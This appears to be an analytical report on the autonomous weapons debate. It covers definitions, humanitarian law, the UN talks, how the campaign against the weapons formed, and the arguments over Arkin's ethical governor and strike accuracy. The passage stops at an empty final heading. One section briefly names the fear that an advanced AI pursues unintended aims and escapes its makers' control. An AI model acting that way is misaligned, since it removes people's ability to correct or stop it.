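# Technical insiders and activists in the autonomous weapons debate, and what AI safety learned from it

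## Autonomous weapons, the people who argued about them, and the terms they used

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Scholars began to warn about such weapons in the early 2000s, and governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. Most campaigners and a majority of governments want a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia holds that the existing law of war already governs these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Defence officials, computer scientists, human rights groups, philosophers and reporters have all taken part in the debate. People worried about advanced AI in general have since studied the debate as a precedent for their own cause.

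Much of the early difficulty was in defining "autonomous". In 2015, diplomats in Geneva invited Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to address them as an AI expert. He recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that his task was to clarify what autonomy meant, judge whether engineers could build such weapons, and weigh the case for and against them. He explained autonomy using chess. The people who write a chess program do not choose its moves. Someone starts the program, the game soon reaches positions nobody has seen before, and the program calculates from the board which enemy piece to take. Russell said a weapon is autonomous in the same way. Its calculation depends on what its camera picks up after the operator has launched it, and it needs no self-awareness or malice.

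The chess comparison helps clear away talk of machine consciousness. It works less well on the point that worries lawyers, because everything on a chessboard is a piece that belongs to one side, while a street in wartime also holds people and things that belong to neither. The comparison also did not persuade everyone present. By his own account, Russell came away very popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans or the British, who he suspected wanted to keep their military lead.

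### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*How (not) to stop the killer robots*, by the political scientists Rosert and Sauer (2020), shows that the definition of autonomous weapons activists now use comes from American military doctrine of 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign, a coalition of non-governmental organisations) later adopted it, as did the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The U.S. Department of Defense's current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers any weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared it with the 2012 version and found that the department had dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change makes little difference, since the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

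Once a person switches on such a weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, speed or a radar signal, and its software compares the readings with a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of tank. If they match, the weapon fires. The person who switched it on therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or where, or when. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that none of this requires artificial intelligence, which is why some quite old weapons fall under the definition.

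A remotely piloted drone does not select its own targets. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper sit on the ground, watch the video feed, choose the target and release the missile. But Davison notes in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that militaries are interested in letting drones that operators now control from a distance use force autonomously. Someone looking at the aircraft might not see the difference.

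Missile defences meet the definition. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile and shoot at it without waiting for a sailor, who would often be too slow. The Pentagon calls such systems "operator-supervised", meaning that someone can step in and stop them. It exempts them from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass, so long as they defend crewed ships or bases against incoming objects such as missiles. Russell also sets them aside because, although they are autonomous, they aim at missiles and not at people.

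People who define autonomous weapons disagree about whether landmines count. A PMN, a Soviet-designed anti-personnel mine, explodes under the weight of a foot, and whoever buried it does not know whose foot it will be. Davison, who advises the ICRC on science, calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon lists them among the weapons its directive does not cover. If mines count, then states already banned one kind of autonomous weapon in the anti-personnel mine treaty of 1997, and campaigners can cite that treaty as a precedent.

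The line between an autonomous weapon and a homing missile is also fine. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as such a group, but a model of aircraft does not. So a missile that a pilot fires at four bombers she has on radar is semi-autonomous, and one she sends to look for any bomber of that type is autonomous, though the hardware might be nearly the same.

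Rosert and Sauer think autonomous weapons have been so hard to regulate because autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, in degrees, and because it leaves no characteristic wound of the kind that made mines and blinding lasers easy to condemn. A decade of diplomacy has not settled what the term means, and in July 2026 Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still treated the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap. The disagreement even affects whether people think the weapons exist. The ICRC considers them already in use in war. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) described humans as still in control, if very remotely, and reported that humanitarian organisations feared weapons would soon decide to kill entirely on their own. Both descriptions can be right, because the ICRC counts mines and ship defences, while NPR had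 in mind drones that hunt people.

### The law and the forum

Humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, is the set of treaties and customs, centred on the Geneva Conventions, that limits what armies may do once a war has begun. Two of its rules come up constantly. Distinction requires fighters to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects, and to spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality allows an attack on a lawful target to harm civilians, but not if the commander expects that harm to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates.

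Both rules depend on circumstances that change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that soldiers requisition to reach the front, which is a military objective only while they are using it. A weapon set to strike vehicles of that shape could as easily hit a family fleeing in one. The ICRC therefore concludes that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge in advance every strike it might make, across the whole area and time in which it is active, and that nobody can do this without tight limits on targets, places and duration. It wants those limits in a new treaty. Its reading of the existing rules is strict, and it concedes that lawyers differ even over when an "attack" with such a weapon begins.

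States have mostly argued about autonomous weapons inside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It is a framework treaty to which states attach separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons and, from 1995, blinding lasers, which they banned before any army had brought them into regular use. As ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), 128 countries have ratified the treaty and they decide by consensus. Any state present can therefore block a decision, which gives the major military powers a reason to keep taking part, since they can't be outvoted, but also lets any one of them prevent an agreement.

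Diplomats and campaigners also needed a term for the human role they wanted to keep. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, supplied "meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep real judgement over each use of force. The idea was popular, but its wording was not settled. The ICRC's *Expert Meeting on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) noted broad agreement among government experts that control had to be "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective". The Pentagon's directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which commits it to less.

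### The people

Technical insiders are people whose standing comes from building, buying or governing the technology. Paul Scharre, for example, led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive. Insiders did not all favour autonomous weapons. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2017 that he did not think it reasonable to let robots decide whether to take a human life. Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, had said much the same at the World Economic Forum a year earlier.

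The campaigning organisations include Human Rights Watch, which brought the issue to a wide public, the Campaign, and the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark helped to found and which works on AI risks more broadly. The ICRC differs somewhat from these groups because it is the guardian of humanitarian law and deals discreetly with governments, but it has called for a treaty just as plainly. It is separate from ICRAC, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which is a much smaller group of scholars.

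Among the ethicists and lawyers, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked how a machine would recognise a soldier trying to surrender, and the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that only humans can make the judgements that humanitarian law demands. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, took up the subject as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Others disagreed, including Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, who has argued that banning the weapons in advance is unwarranted because commanders could use some of them lawfully.

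Journalists reported the debate to people who would never read a working paper. Imogen Foulkes covered the 2026 talks for NPR, and Jamey Keaten covered them for the Associated Press in a story that ABC News ran. Newsletters now do some of this reporting too. In one, Løvold (2026) reported the outcome the same day, under the title *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Reporters and editors also influenced the terms people used. Rosert and Sauer observe that "killer robots" appealed to the media and that news items routinely came with a picture of the Terminator.

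In this report, activists are people who work publicly for a ban or a limit, whatever their training, and they are often insiders too. Russell is the clearest example. He had studied AI for decades and spent more than ten years on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty. He also sat on a regional committee of Human Rights Watch, which emailed him in February 2013 to ask for his support. He was confused at first, then suggested that computer scientists might start with a professional code of conduct. Two years later he was advising diplomats as a neutral-sounding "AI expert", and within months he was helping to launch an open letter for a ban. This doesn't make his technical judgements wrong, but an American delegate listening to him in 2015 was hearing evidence and advocacy from the same person, as he would have been if a Pentagon engineer had spoken.

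Scharre took a different route, leaving government for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) explained to the public the new version of a policy he had helped to write. He does not campaign against autonomous weapons as such, but he argues publicly, and his authority comes from having worked in government. Several of the scholars are also hard to classify. Sparrow and Asaro, for example, helped to found ICRAC and were organising against the weapons while they published on their ethics.

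### A short chronology

- 2004: The German physicist Jürgen Altmann publishes one of the early scholarly warnings that Rosert and Sauer cite.
- 2009: Altmann and a few other scholars form ICRAC.
- November 2012: The Pentagon issues its first directive on autonomy in weapons, as Human Rights Watch takes up the issue.
- April 2013: Non-governmental organisations launch the Campaign.
- 2014: CCW states hold their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons.
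- July 2015: Russell and colleagues publish an open letter for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people sign.
- November 2017: *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny armed drones, premieres at the CCW meeting in Geneva.
- March 2021: UN investigators report that Kargu-2 drones hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.
- January 2023: The Pentagon reissues its directive with the definition almost unchanged.
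- Late 2023: A resolution on autonomous weapons wins the support of 164 states in the UN General Assembly, by the count of the ICRC (2024).
- November 2026: The CCW's Seventh Review Conference agrees to two more years of talks, with no commitment to a binding treaty.

### The other dispute

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Some fear that people will misuse a capable system, for instance to design a pathogen. Others fear that a system will pursue aims its makers did not intend and that they will no longer be able to stop it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, have warned of this risk, as has Russell. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined them in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside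 pandemics and nuclear war.

AI safety is compared with the autonomous weapons debate partly because some of the same people are involved in both. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute funded *Slaughterbots* and in 2023 published the best-known open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI models. The situations also seem similar. In both, experts warn about a technology from their own field, governments fear falling behind a rival, and the public knows *The Terminator*. But some differences could undermine the analogy. Autonomous weapons fall under a body of law more than a century old, and some have been in service for decades, so diplomats can ask what a given weapon did and to whom, which nobody can yet ask about a catastrophe from advanced AI. The chief executives who signed the 2023 statement were also still building the technology they warned about, whereas Roger Carr was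 not in that position when he pledged that BAE would never let its machines decide to kill.

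## How scientists' warnings became a campaign

In late 2013 the states in the CCW agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer report that governments almost unanimously credit campaigning organisations with putting the issue on the UN's agenda. But those organisations were not the first to worry about it. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign from Human Rights Watch, acknowledges in the foreword to Hunt's *Campaigners Kit* (2020), a handbook for activists, that roboticists and AI experts raised the alarm. For several years, hardly anyone with the power to act on the issue wanted to do so.

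Political scientists who study such campaigns describe a fairly regular route. A few specialists notice a problem and publish warnings. They rarely have staff, money or contacts in foreign ministries, so they take the issue to a gatekeeper, an established organisation whose backing makes others take an issue seriously. The gatekeeper's staff consider, among other things, whether it fits their existing work. If they turn it down, the specialists usually go back to writing papers. If they take it on, they assign researchers and publish a report. Smaller organisations then sign up, because the gatekeeper brings credibility and access to officials. Together they form a coalition, agree on one demand and start lobbying governments.

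For weapons, the gatekeepers are Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Rosert and Sauer note that talks on new rules followed when the two committed to small arms, but not in the case of depleted uranium, which the two neglected. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied how gatekeepers choose issues in her book *"Lost" Causes* (2014). According to a review of the book in E-International Relations, an issue does best when it has an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator and a credible remedy. It should also differ from the gatekeeper's other causes without clashing with them. Autonomous weapons met these criteria poorly in 2007, since no army was yet known to have used one to hunt people.

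### From a physicist's papers to Parliament Square

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund, came to the subject through arms control. In 2002 he and Mark Gubrud wrote about the risks of military nanotechnology and the need to control it in advance, and by 2004 he was also warning about autonomous weapons. Few people outside his field read this work, but Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield with no experience of advocacy, reached a much larger audience. In August 2007 he published a Guardian article titled "Robot Wars Are a Reality", and he began asking states to negotiate a global code of conduct. He worried about how such robots would work in practice, and told reporters in 2008 that he could see no way for an autonomous robot to tell combatants from civilians.

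*Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019) reconstructed the events partly from interviews with campaigners. According to the paper, Richard Moyes, a professional campaigner then at the British organisation Landmine Action, said in March 2008 that he would like to campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons once the campaign against cluster munitions had finished. His colleagues gave the idea little support.

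In September 2009 Sharkey, Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) to press for limits on military robots. They asked the big disarmament organisations to take up the issue, but both Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross declined. By Carpenter's account, no non-governmental organisation had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda in spring 2011, though the Dutch group IKV Pax Christi published a report on drones and robots in warfare that May.

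In September 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the ICRC, mentioned autonomous weapons in a speech in San Remo about new technology and the law of war. The next month the subject appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that her colleagues passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency". On 5 March 2012 Article 36, which Moyes and Thomas Nash had founded the year before, became the first non-governmental organisation to call publicly for a ban.

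On 17 November 2012 seven organisations met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. Two days later Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* with the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. Steve Goose, who ran Human Rights Watch's arms division, edited it, and Jody Williams, who had led the campaign against landmines, commented on it at length. *Losing Humanity* argued that humanitarian law requires human judgement, which machines lack, so states should ban autonomous weapons before anyone fields them. Lawyers who thought the report misread the law soon attacked it.

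The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013, with a friendly robot named David Wreckham handing out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. In May the UN Human Rights Council discussed autonomous weapons for the first time.

Sources disagree about who founded the coalition, which affects how much credit the scientists should get. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner's Kit* (2019) dates the founding to October 2012 and counts ICRAC among the seven co-founders. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date the decisive meeting to 17 November and list seven organisations, not including ICRAC. Drawing on Wareham's recollections, they say Human Rights Watch first talked to the groups it knew from earlier campaigns and only then invited Sharkey to join. ICRAC was on the steering committee by the launch. Wareham also wrote the kit's foreword, so the two accounts may reflect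 different ideas of what counts as founding.

### Why the gatekeepers said no

Carpenter attributes the early refusals to campaigners' fear of looking silly. In *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014), she writes that organisations turned ICRAC down precisely because of the hype around such weapons. The press had been invoking *The Terminator* since at least 2007, and campaigners expected critics to accuse them of spreading Hollywood fears. On the blog Duck of Minerva, she quotes one campaigner as saying, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." Even Article 36 was defensive, conceding in its 2012 call that some people might dismiss the subject as science fiction.

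Carpenter came to robots while studying why organisations that work on war and civilians take up some problems and ignore others. Robots turned out to be a good example of a neglected problem. She had already argued in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011) that the best-connected organisations largely decide which weapons get a campaign. By her measure, autonomous weapons had zero salience among disarmament groups in 2009. She and her colleagues also ran focus groups with practitioners. According to the project's grant record on Grantome, they asked what was on the agenda, what was missing from it, and why.

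*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter, Duygulu, Montgomery and colleagues, 2014) sorted the focus groups' answers into five sets of factors, including the qualities of the person promoting an issue and the wider political situation. Participants mentioned all five, but when they judged particular issues, they relied far more consistently on the nature of the issue and how it fitted into relations among the organisations. This suggests that ICRAC's main handicap was its subject, and that four better-known professors would probably have got a similar answer.

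It is harder to say how much of the refusal came from fear of ridicule, because the evidence is people's own accounts of their decisions, and they gave other reasons too. They told Carpenter that civilians in war zones faced far more serious threats, and that no one had yet developed or deployed the weapons. Those are respectable reasons for a small staff with a limited budget, but someone who mainly feared embarrassment might also give them, and interviews can't easily distinguish the two cases.

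*"Lost" Causes* has only three main cases, and in one of them gatekeepers rejected an issue unrelated to films. Activists against infant male circumcision failed to win over Amnesty International because they had no medical proof of harm and the perpetrators would have been parents. Their cause also competed with the campaign against female genital mutilation. The reviewer in E-International Relations thought Carpenter's larger omission was saying little about the decision-makers' personal interests.

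Carpenter also had some sympathy for the Campaign. *The SkyNet factor* defends it against the charge of scaremongering, and for a later article, *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading advocates and observed the Campaign's events in person. This is normal for her kind of research and gave her access that a more distant scholar would not have had. But it also means her account of the refusals comes mostly from people who had since changed their minds and could laugh about their earlier caution.

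### The people who changed jobs

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think Carpenter gives the big organisations too much credit. They start by asking why anyone would campaign against a weapon that did not exist when they could have campaigned against depleted uranium or drones, a question Carpenter had also raised in World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*. Autonomous weapons had no victims to photograph, there was no friendly government to sponsor a treaty, and campaigns against nuclear and explosive weapons were already competing for the same money.

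Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that a small group of professionals moved from one weapons campaign to the next. Wareham helped coordinate the landmine campaign in the 1990s, worked on cluster munitions and small arms at Oxfam in New Zealand, and later joined Human Rights Watch. Nash coordinated the cluster munitions coalition before he and Moyes set up Article 36. He told the researchers that he and Moyes saw no existing organisation that would give them the flexibility to work on any weapon that needed attention. Seven of the eight organisations on the Campaign's first steering committee had worked closely on landmines, or had leaders who had.

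When these campaigners finish one treaty, they look for another where they can use the same contacts and arguments. They also want to start early, because a coalition's founders decide how it describes the problem and who works on it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen call this competing for "issue-control". On their reading, Human Rights Watch hurried to catch up after Article 36 made its call.

The two accounts conflict most directly over Kellenberger's speech. Carpenter treats it as the moment when the issue became respectable. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found that the relevant passage was cautious and came after cyberwarfare and drones. Kellenberger said the central challenge was whether such systems could discriminate as the law requires, that nobody had yet weaponised them, and that they might cause fewer civilian casualties than conventional weapons. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen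 are right that the speech was not a call to action, but it could still have made the subject safer to mention. The memo at Human Rights Watch appeared a month later, though nothing in Wareham's account links the two.

Their own theory has a similar problem with dates. Human Rights Watch had written about the subject five months before Article 36 spoke up, so rivalry can explain at most why Human Rights Watch hurried. Wareham described to them old allies agreeing on a plan, and they inferred the fear of losing control. Carpenter had also written, in *Networks in Arms*, that Article 36's position between the separate single-weapon networks might let it start campaigns around neglected weapons.

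Article 36's call in March 2012 produced no coalition. Duck of Minerva reports that within a month of *Losing Humanity*, nine well-known organisations had joined the steering committee. Some of that speed was planned, since the core members had agreed to work together two days before the report came out. But they agreed after Human Rights Watch had committed itself, as the gatekeeper theory predicts. Most likely, the professionals who moved between jobs brought the issue in and kept it alive, and it became a campaign only when one of the largest organisations backed it.

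Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's method also has weaknesses. They mapped the coalition partly by counting links between organisations' websites, then added interviews and career histories from LinkedIn and Facebook. Links show which organisations know each other, but may not show which ones do the work. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had the highest centrality score in the Campaign, but when the researchers searched its disarmament programme's website in 2017, "killer robots" appeared 28 times and "nuclear ban negotiations" 228 times.

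### How much of the delay was ridicule

Carpenter counts six years between the scientists' first public warnings in 2007 and the campaign's launch. The delay is four years if counted only to Kellenberger's speech, and nine if counted from Altmann's warning in 2004. The charge that autonomous weapons were science fiction may not explain the six years, because campaigns against other weapons were also slow to form without facing that charge. Handicap International, a charity that works with people injured by mines, suggested a ban on cluster munitions in 1998. Human Rights Watch and Landmine Action opposed it at first, and the coalition for a ban formed only in 2003, after cluster bombs had already killed civilians in Kosovo. The ICRC was worrying about landmines in the 1950s and didn't endorse a ban until 1994.

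Blinding lasers are a closer comparison because they were also new. Rosert and Sauer found that when experts discussed them as future weapons in the 1970s, the lasers seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already burned people. The ICRC took up the issue only in 1989. So weapons that do not yet exist seem to get attention later, whether or not anyone has made a film about them.

Until the convention on cluster munitions came into force in August 2010, the campaigners who might have taken up robots were also busy seeking ratifications. Moyes had said in 2008 that robots would have to wait for this work. He and his allies then turned first to explosive weapons in towns and cities, and launched a network on that subject in March 2011. If ridicule alone held the issue back, it probably did so mostly between late 2010 and late 2012, which would make the delay it caused closer to two years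 than six. That estimate assumes Human Rights Watch was as stretched as the smaller groups, which may be wrong because it had far more staff.

The effect of the lost time is even less certain. The Pentagon wrote its 2012 directive, which contains the definition campaigners now use, before there was an organised campaign to challenge it. An earlier start might have changed that text, or it might have given defence officials more practice at rebutting a case that no real incidents yet supported.

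### What ICRAC gained and lost

The scientists who founded ICRAC got much of what they wanted in November 2013, four years after the group began, when it delivered a statement to the CCW states and they agreed to take up autonomous weapons. *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots* (E-International Relations, 2014), by Matthew Bolton and his co-author Mitchell, describes the thinking behind this effort. Scholars and activists in the Campaign believed that social norms shape what states build, and Sharkey called autonomous weapons "evitable".

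Bolton and Mitchell later studied ICRAC. They argue that its members moved from academic obscurity to the centre of a global campaign, and that scholarship and diplomacy shaped each other along the way, so it makes little sense to separate pure science from politics. They also think the group's success had a downside, which they call "gentrification". ICRAC began as a collective of scholars who cared a good deal about how they worked together, and dealing with diplomats helped turn it into a more conventional civil society organisation. Its website gives some idea of this, listing a vice-chair, a membership secretary and two liaisons to the Campaign among its officers.

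Bolton was not neutral. ICRAC lists him as a member, and he wrote Article 36's 2012 call for a ban with Nash and Moyes. He could see things an outsider would miss, and his reasons to think well of the group perhaps make the unflattering word more believable.

The scientists may also have lost some control over what the campaign demanded. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen say that ICRAC wanted regulation, which would have meant long technical arguments about degrees of autonomy and how engineers program robots, subjects its members knew better than anyone else in the coalition. Human Rights Watch knew how to campaign for a ban on humanitarian grounds. "We don't do arms control," Wareham told them. But the scientists were less reluctant than this account suggests, since ICRAC had published its own "Scientists' Call to Ban Autonomous Lethal Robots" in September 2012, two months before *Losing Humanity*.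 Still, their instincts differed from those of Human Rights Watch. Sharkey had first proposed a code of conduct for states, much as Russell would later propose one for computer scientists.

Human Rights Watch had already chosen its arguments when it wrote to Russell. As he recalled in Issues in Science and Technology, the group raised the technical concern that robots might mistake children with toy guns for combatants, but also warned that they would lack the compassion that can stop a soldier from killing civilians.

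## The arguments each side chose

In an example from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), two children are playing with toy guns close to a soldier when their frightened mother runs up, shouting for them to stop. If the soldier is human, he could see that she is afraid and that the children are only playing, and hold his fire. A robot might see one person running at it and two more with weapons, and attack.

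Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons could never be lawful. The armies most likely to have them first, those of the United States, Israel and Europe, were mostly fighting insurgents who wore no uniform. Soldiers had to judge from people's behaviour who was taking part in the fighting. That meant reading their intentions, which Human Rights Watch thought a machine without emotions couldn't do. It also thought machines couldn't judge proportionality. A robot aircraft that spotted an enemy leader in a city would have to weigh the value of killing him, which changes as the war goes on, against the lives of the people nearby, whose number could change as cars came and went or a school bus turned into the street.

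Sharkey (2012) made a more technical case in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*. He wrote that robots had no sensors or vision software good enough to separate fighters from civilians in an insurgency, or to recognise someone who was wounded or surrendering. Programmers also had no usable definition of a civilian, since the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines one only as a person who is not a combatant. Even with adequate sensors and a definition, a robot would lack common sense about what goes on in a battle. He gave the example of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives on the radar if the signal matches none in its database of friendly ones. It cannot tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

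Sharkey claimed less than Human Rights Watch. He suspected that no computer would ever match human judgement here, but added in a footnote that as a scientist he couldn't exclude a surprise. Human Rights Watch wrote that robots "inherently lack" certain qualities. It relied partly on the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who had argued that a system without emotions could not use its own states to predict other people's. That is fair, but a program might predict people's states some other way, for instance from thousands of recordings of how frightened people move.

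This is why the objection that a weapon can't tell a farmer from a gunman weakens with each advance in machine vision. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), wrote that the argument might have an "expiration date". They noted that opponents of a ban were already using this point, and that it drew campaigners into rather pointless disputes about software that did not yet exist. One such opponent, Evan Ackerman, wrote in IEEE Spectrum that robots could soon identify fighters as well as people can. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes the checks he proposed for the robot, such as whether the target has a weapon and whether the weapon is pointing at you. A robot could get both wrong when facing a child with a toy gun, so Ackerman's reply was too quick. But he was writing in 2015, and software has become far better at interpreting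 a scene since then.

Even if the technology never improves, the argument is also weak where there are few civilians, such as on the high seas or in an area on land that a commander believes is empty of them. Rosert and Sauer warned that a campaign built on protecting civilians might therefore lead to restrictions on where armies use the weapons, and not to the ban it wanted. A post on Lawfare, an American blog on national security law, went further and argued that a pre-emptive ban would itself erode distinction and proportionality. If machines turned out to be more careful than soldiers, a ban would oblige armies to keep using soldiers.

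### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who did some of his research for the US Army, agreed with Human Rights Watch that autonomous weapons should be judged by whether they obey the law of war. But he thought critics were comparing robots with an ideal soldier. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* compares them with real soldiers, citing a survey of American troops in Iraq that the Surgeon General's office reported in 2006. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had mistreated a noncombatant, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

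Arkin then listed ways in which a robot might do better. It does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure. It will have better sensors than a person, combine information from many sources faster, and feel no anger or fear. He believed that an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 partly because its crew, under stress, fitted new information to what they already expected. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes. Arkin did not think robots would be perfect, but he was convinced that they could behave more ethically than human soldiers can. He hoped nobody would ever need them.

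The survey supports Arkin's argument less than it appears to. His comparison requires knowing how often soldiers wrongly kill civilians, but the survey's figure for mistreatment includes soldiers who kicked someone or damaged property without need. The survey still shows that the human standard is not very high.

His proposal for building such a robot was the "ethical governor", which he named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. It is software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. In the prototype, which ran in a simulator, it worked like this:

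1. The robot's control software proposes to fire at something.
2. The governor turns the data from the sensors and the mission plan into simple statements, for instance that it has identified the target, that the target is inside the permitted zone, or that a hospital is nearby.
3. It checks these against a list of prohibitions, some from the law of war and some from the orders for that mission. If any one of them applies, the governor blocks the shot.
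4. If none applies, it looks for an order that requires the attack. If there isn't one, the robot does not fire.
5. It estimates the harm to bystanders. It starts with the most effective weapon on board, tries different release points, and picks the one that does least damage. Then it looks up in a table how much damage a target of that importance can justify. If the damage is too high, it tries a weaker weapon.
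6. It lets the robot fire if some weapon passes, and otherwise blocks the attack.

Arkin's team tested a simulated drone in two scenarios. In one, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In the other, the drone found a convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The governor found a release point from which a large guided bomb would spare both buildings and probably kill anyone in the taxi.

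The simulation had already identified the taxi for the drone. Sharkey's best reply was that the governor is a "back-end system" that depends entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet built. It could not by itself tell a baby from a wounded soldier, or a granny in a wheelchair from a tank. Arkin more or less agreed, listing software that could reliably tell fighters from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remained.

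Sharkey also thought the governor solved only the easy half of proportionality, choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm. In his example, an army attacks something near a school with 200 children in it, and good software might mean that 50 of them die instead of all 200. The hard half is deciding whether to attack at all. In the prototype, people had in effect made that decision beforehand by filling in the table of acceptable damage with hypothetical values.

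Sharkey also objected to Arkin's wording. Arkin had designed a variable called "guilt", a number that rises each time a human reports a violation and stops the robot firing once it passes a threshold. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat and suggested that "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name. He quotes a 2012 report in which a Pentagon advisory board similarly concluded that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality was a distraction from writing good rules for their use.

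None of this refutes Arkin's claim that robots could one day do better than human soldiers. Human Rights Watch responded that emotions also stop people from killing. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and a dictator with robots would not face such refusals. It also cited a survey Arkin had helped conduct, in which more than half the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a life in war.

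After Arkin's argument, critics had to show that robots would make more mistakes than people do, not just describe a mistake a robot might make. Ackerman applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars, saying that if a car were even 5 per cent more likely to keep you safe than your own driving, you would be better off letting it drive.

### Accuracy and the number of strikes

The comparison with cars assumes that people would drive about as much as before. In a hypothetical example, an army carries out 100 strikes with remotely piloted drones and hits the wrong people in 10 of them. It then buys autonomous weapons with an error rate of only 2 per cent. Because they are cheap and need no crews, it carries out 1,000 strikes and hits the wrong people in 20. The error rate is one-fifth of what it was, but civilians suffer twice as many wrongful strikes because the army attacks ten times as often.

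If the army had kept to 100 strikes, the new weapons would have cut the wrongful ones from 10 to 2, and Arkin would be right. He did say he was comparing robots and soldiers under comparable circumstances. But at 500 strikes, the new weapons would produce 10 wrongful ones, as many as before. So greater accuracy protects civilians only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of strikes rises.

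There are good reasons to expect more strikes. Russell, in Issues in Science and Technology, pointed out that the American and British case for accuracy assumes armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now. He thought civilian casualties could be far greater if other parties used the weapons, or if they were used more often or in less clear-cut settings. In those settings the 2 per cent would probably rise too. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, added that governments which risk fewer of their own soldiers face fewer political consequences for going to war.

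The example also leaves out some points in the weapons' favour. Some of the extra 900 strikes might replace shelling or a ground assault that would have killed more civilians. A mistaken strike by a small drone may kill one person, while one by a large bomb may kill thirty. A commander would also say that 980 of the army's strikes hit the right target, up from 90, and that this might end the war sooner. Arithmetic can't settle these points, but they concern how armies will use the weapons, which accuracy tests on a firing range don't measure.

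Russell concluded that the emphasis on accuracy was misguided on both sides, and that the campaign's focus on accidental targeting had been "a strategic mistake". But he acknowledged that accidental targeting was one of the main concerns that got states to discuss the weapons in 2014. It may have been a good argument for starting the talks but a poor one to rely on afterwards.

### Who is responsible

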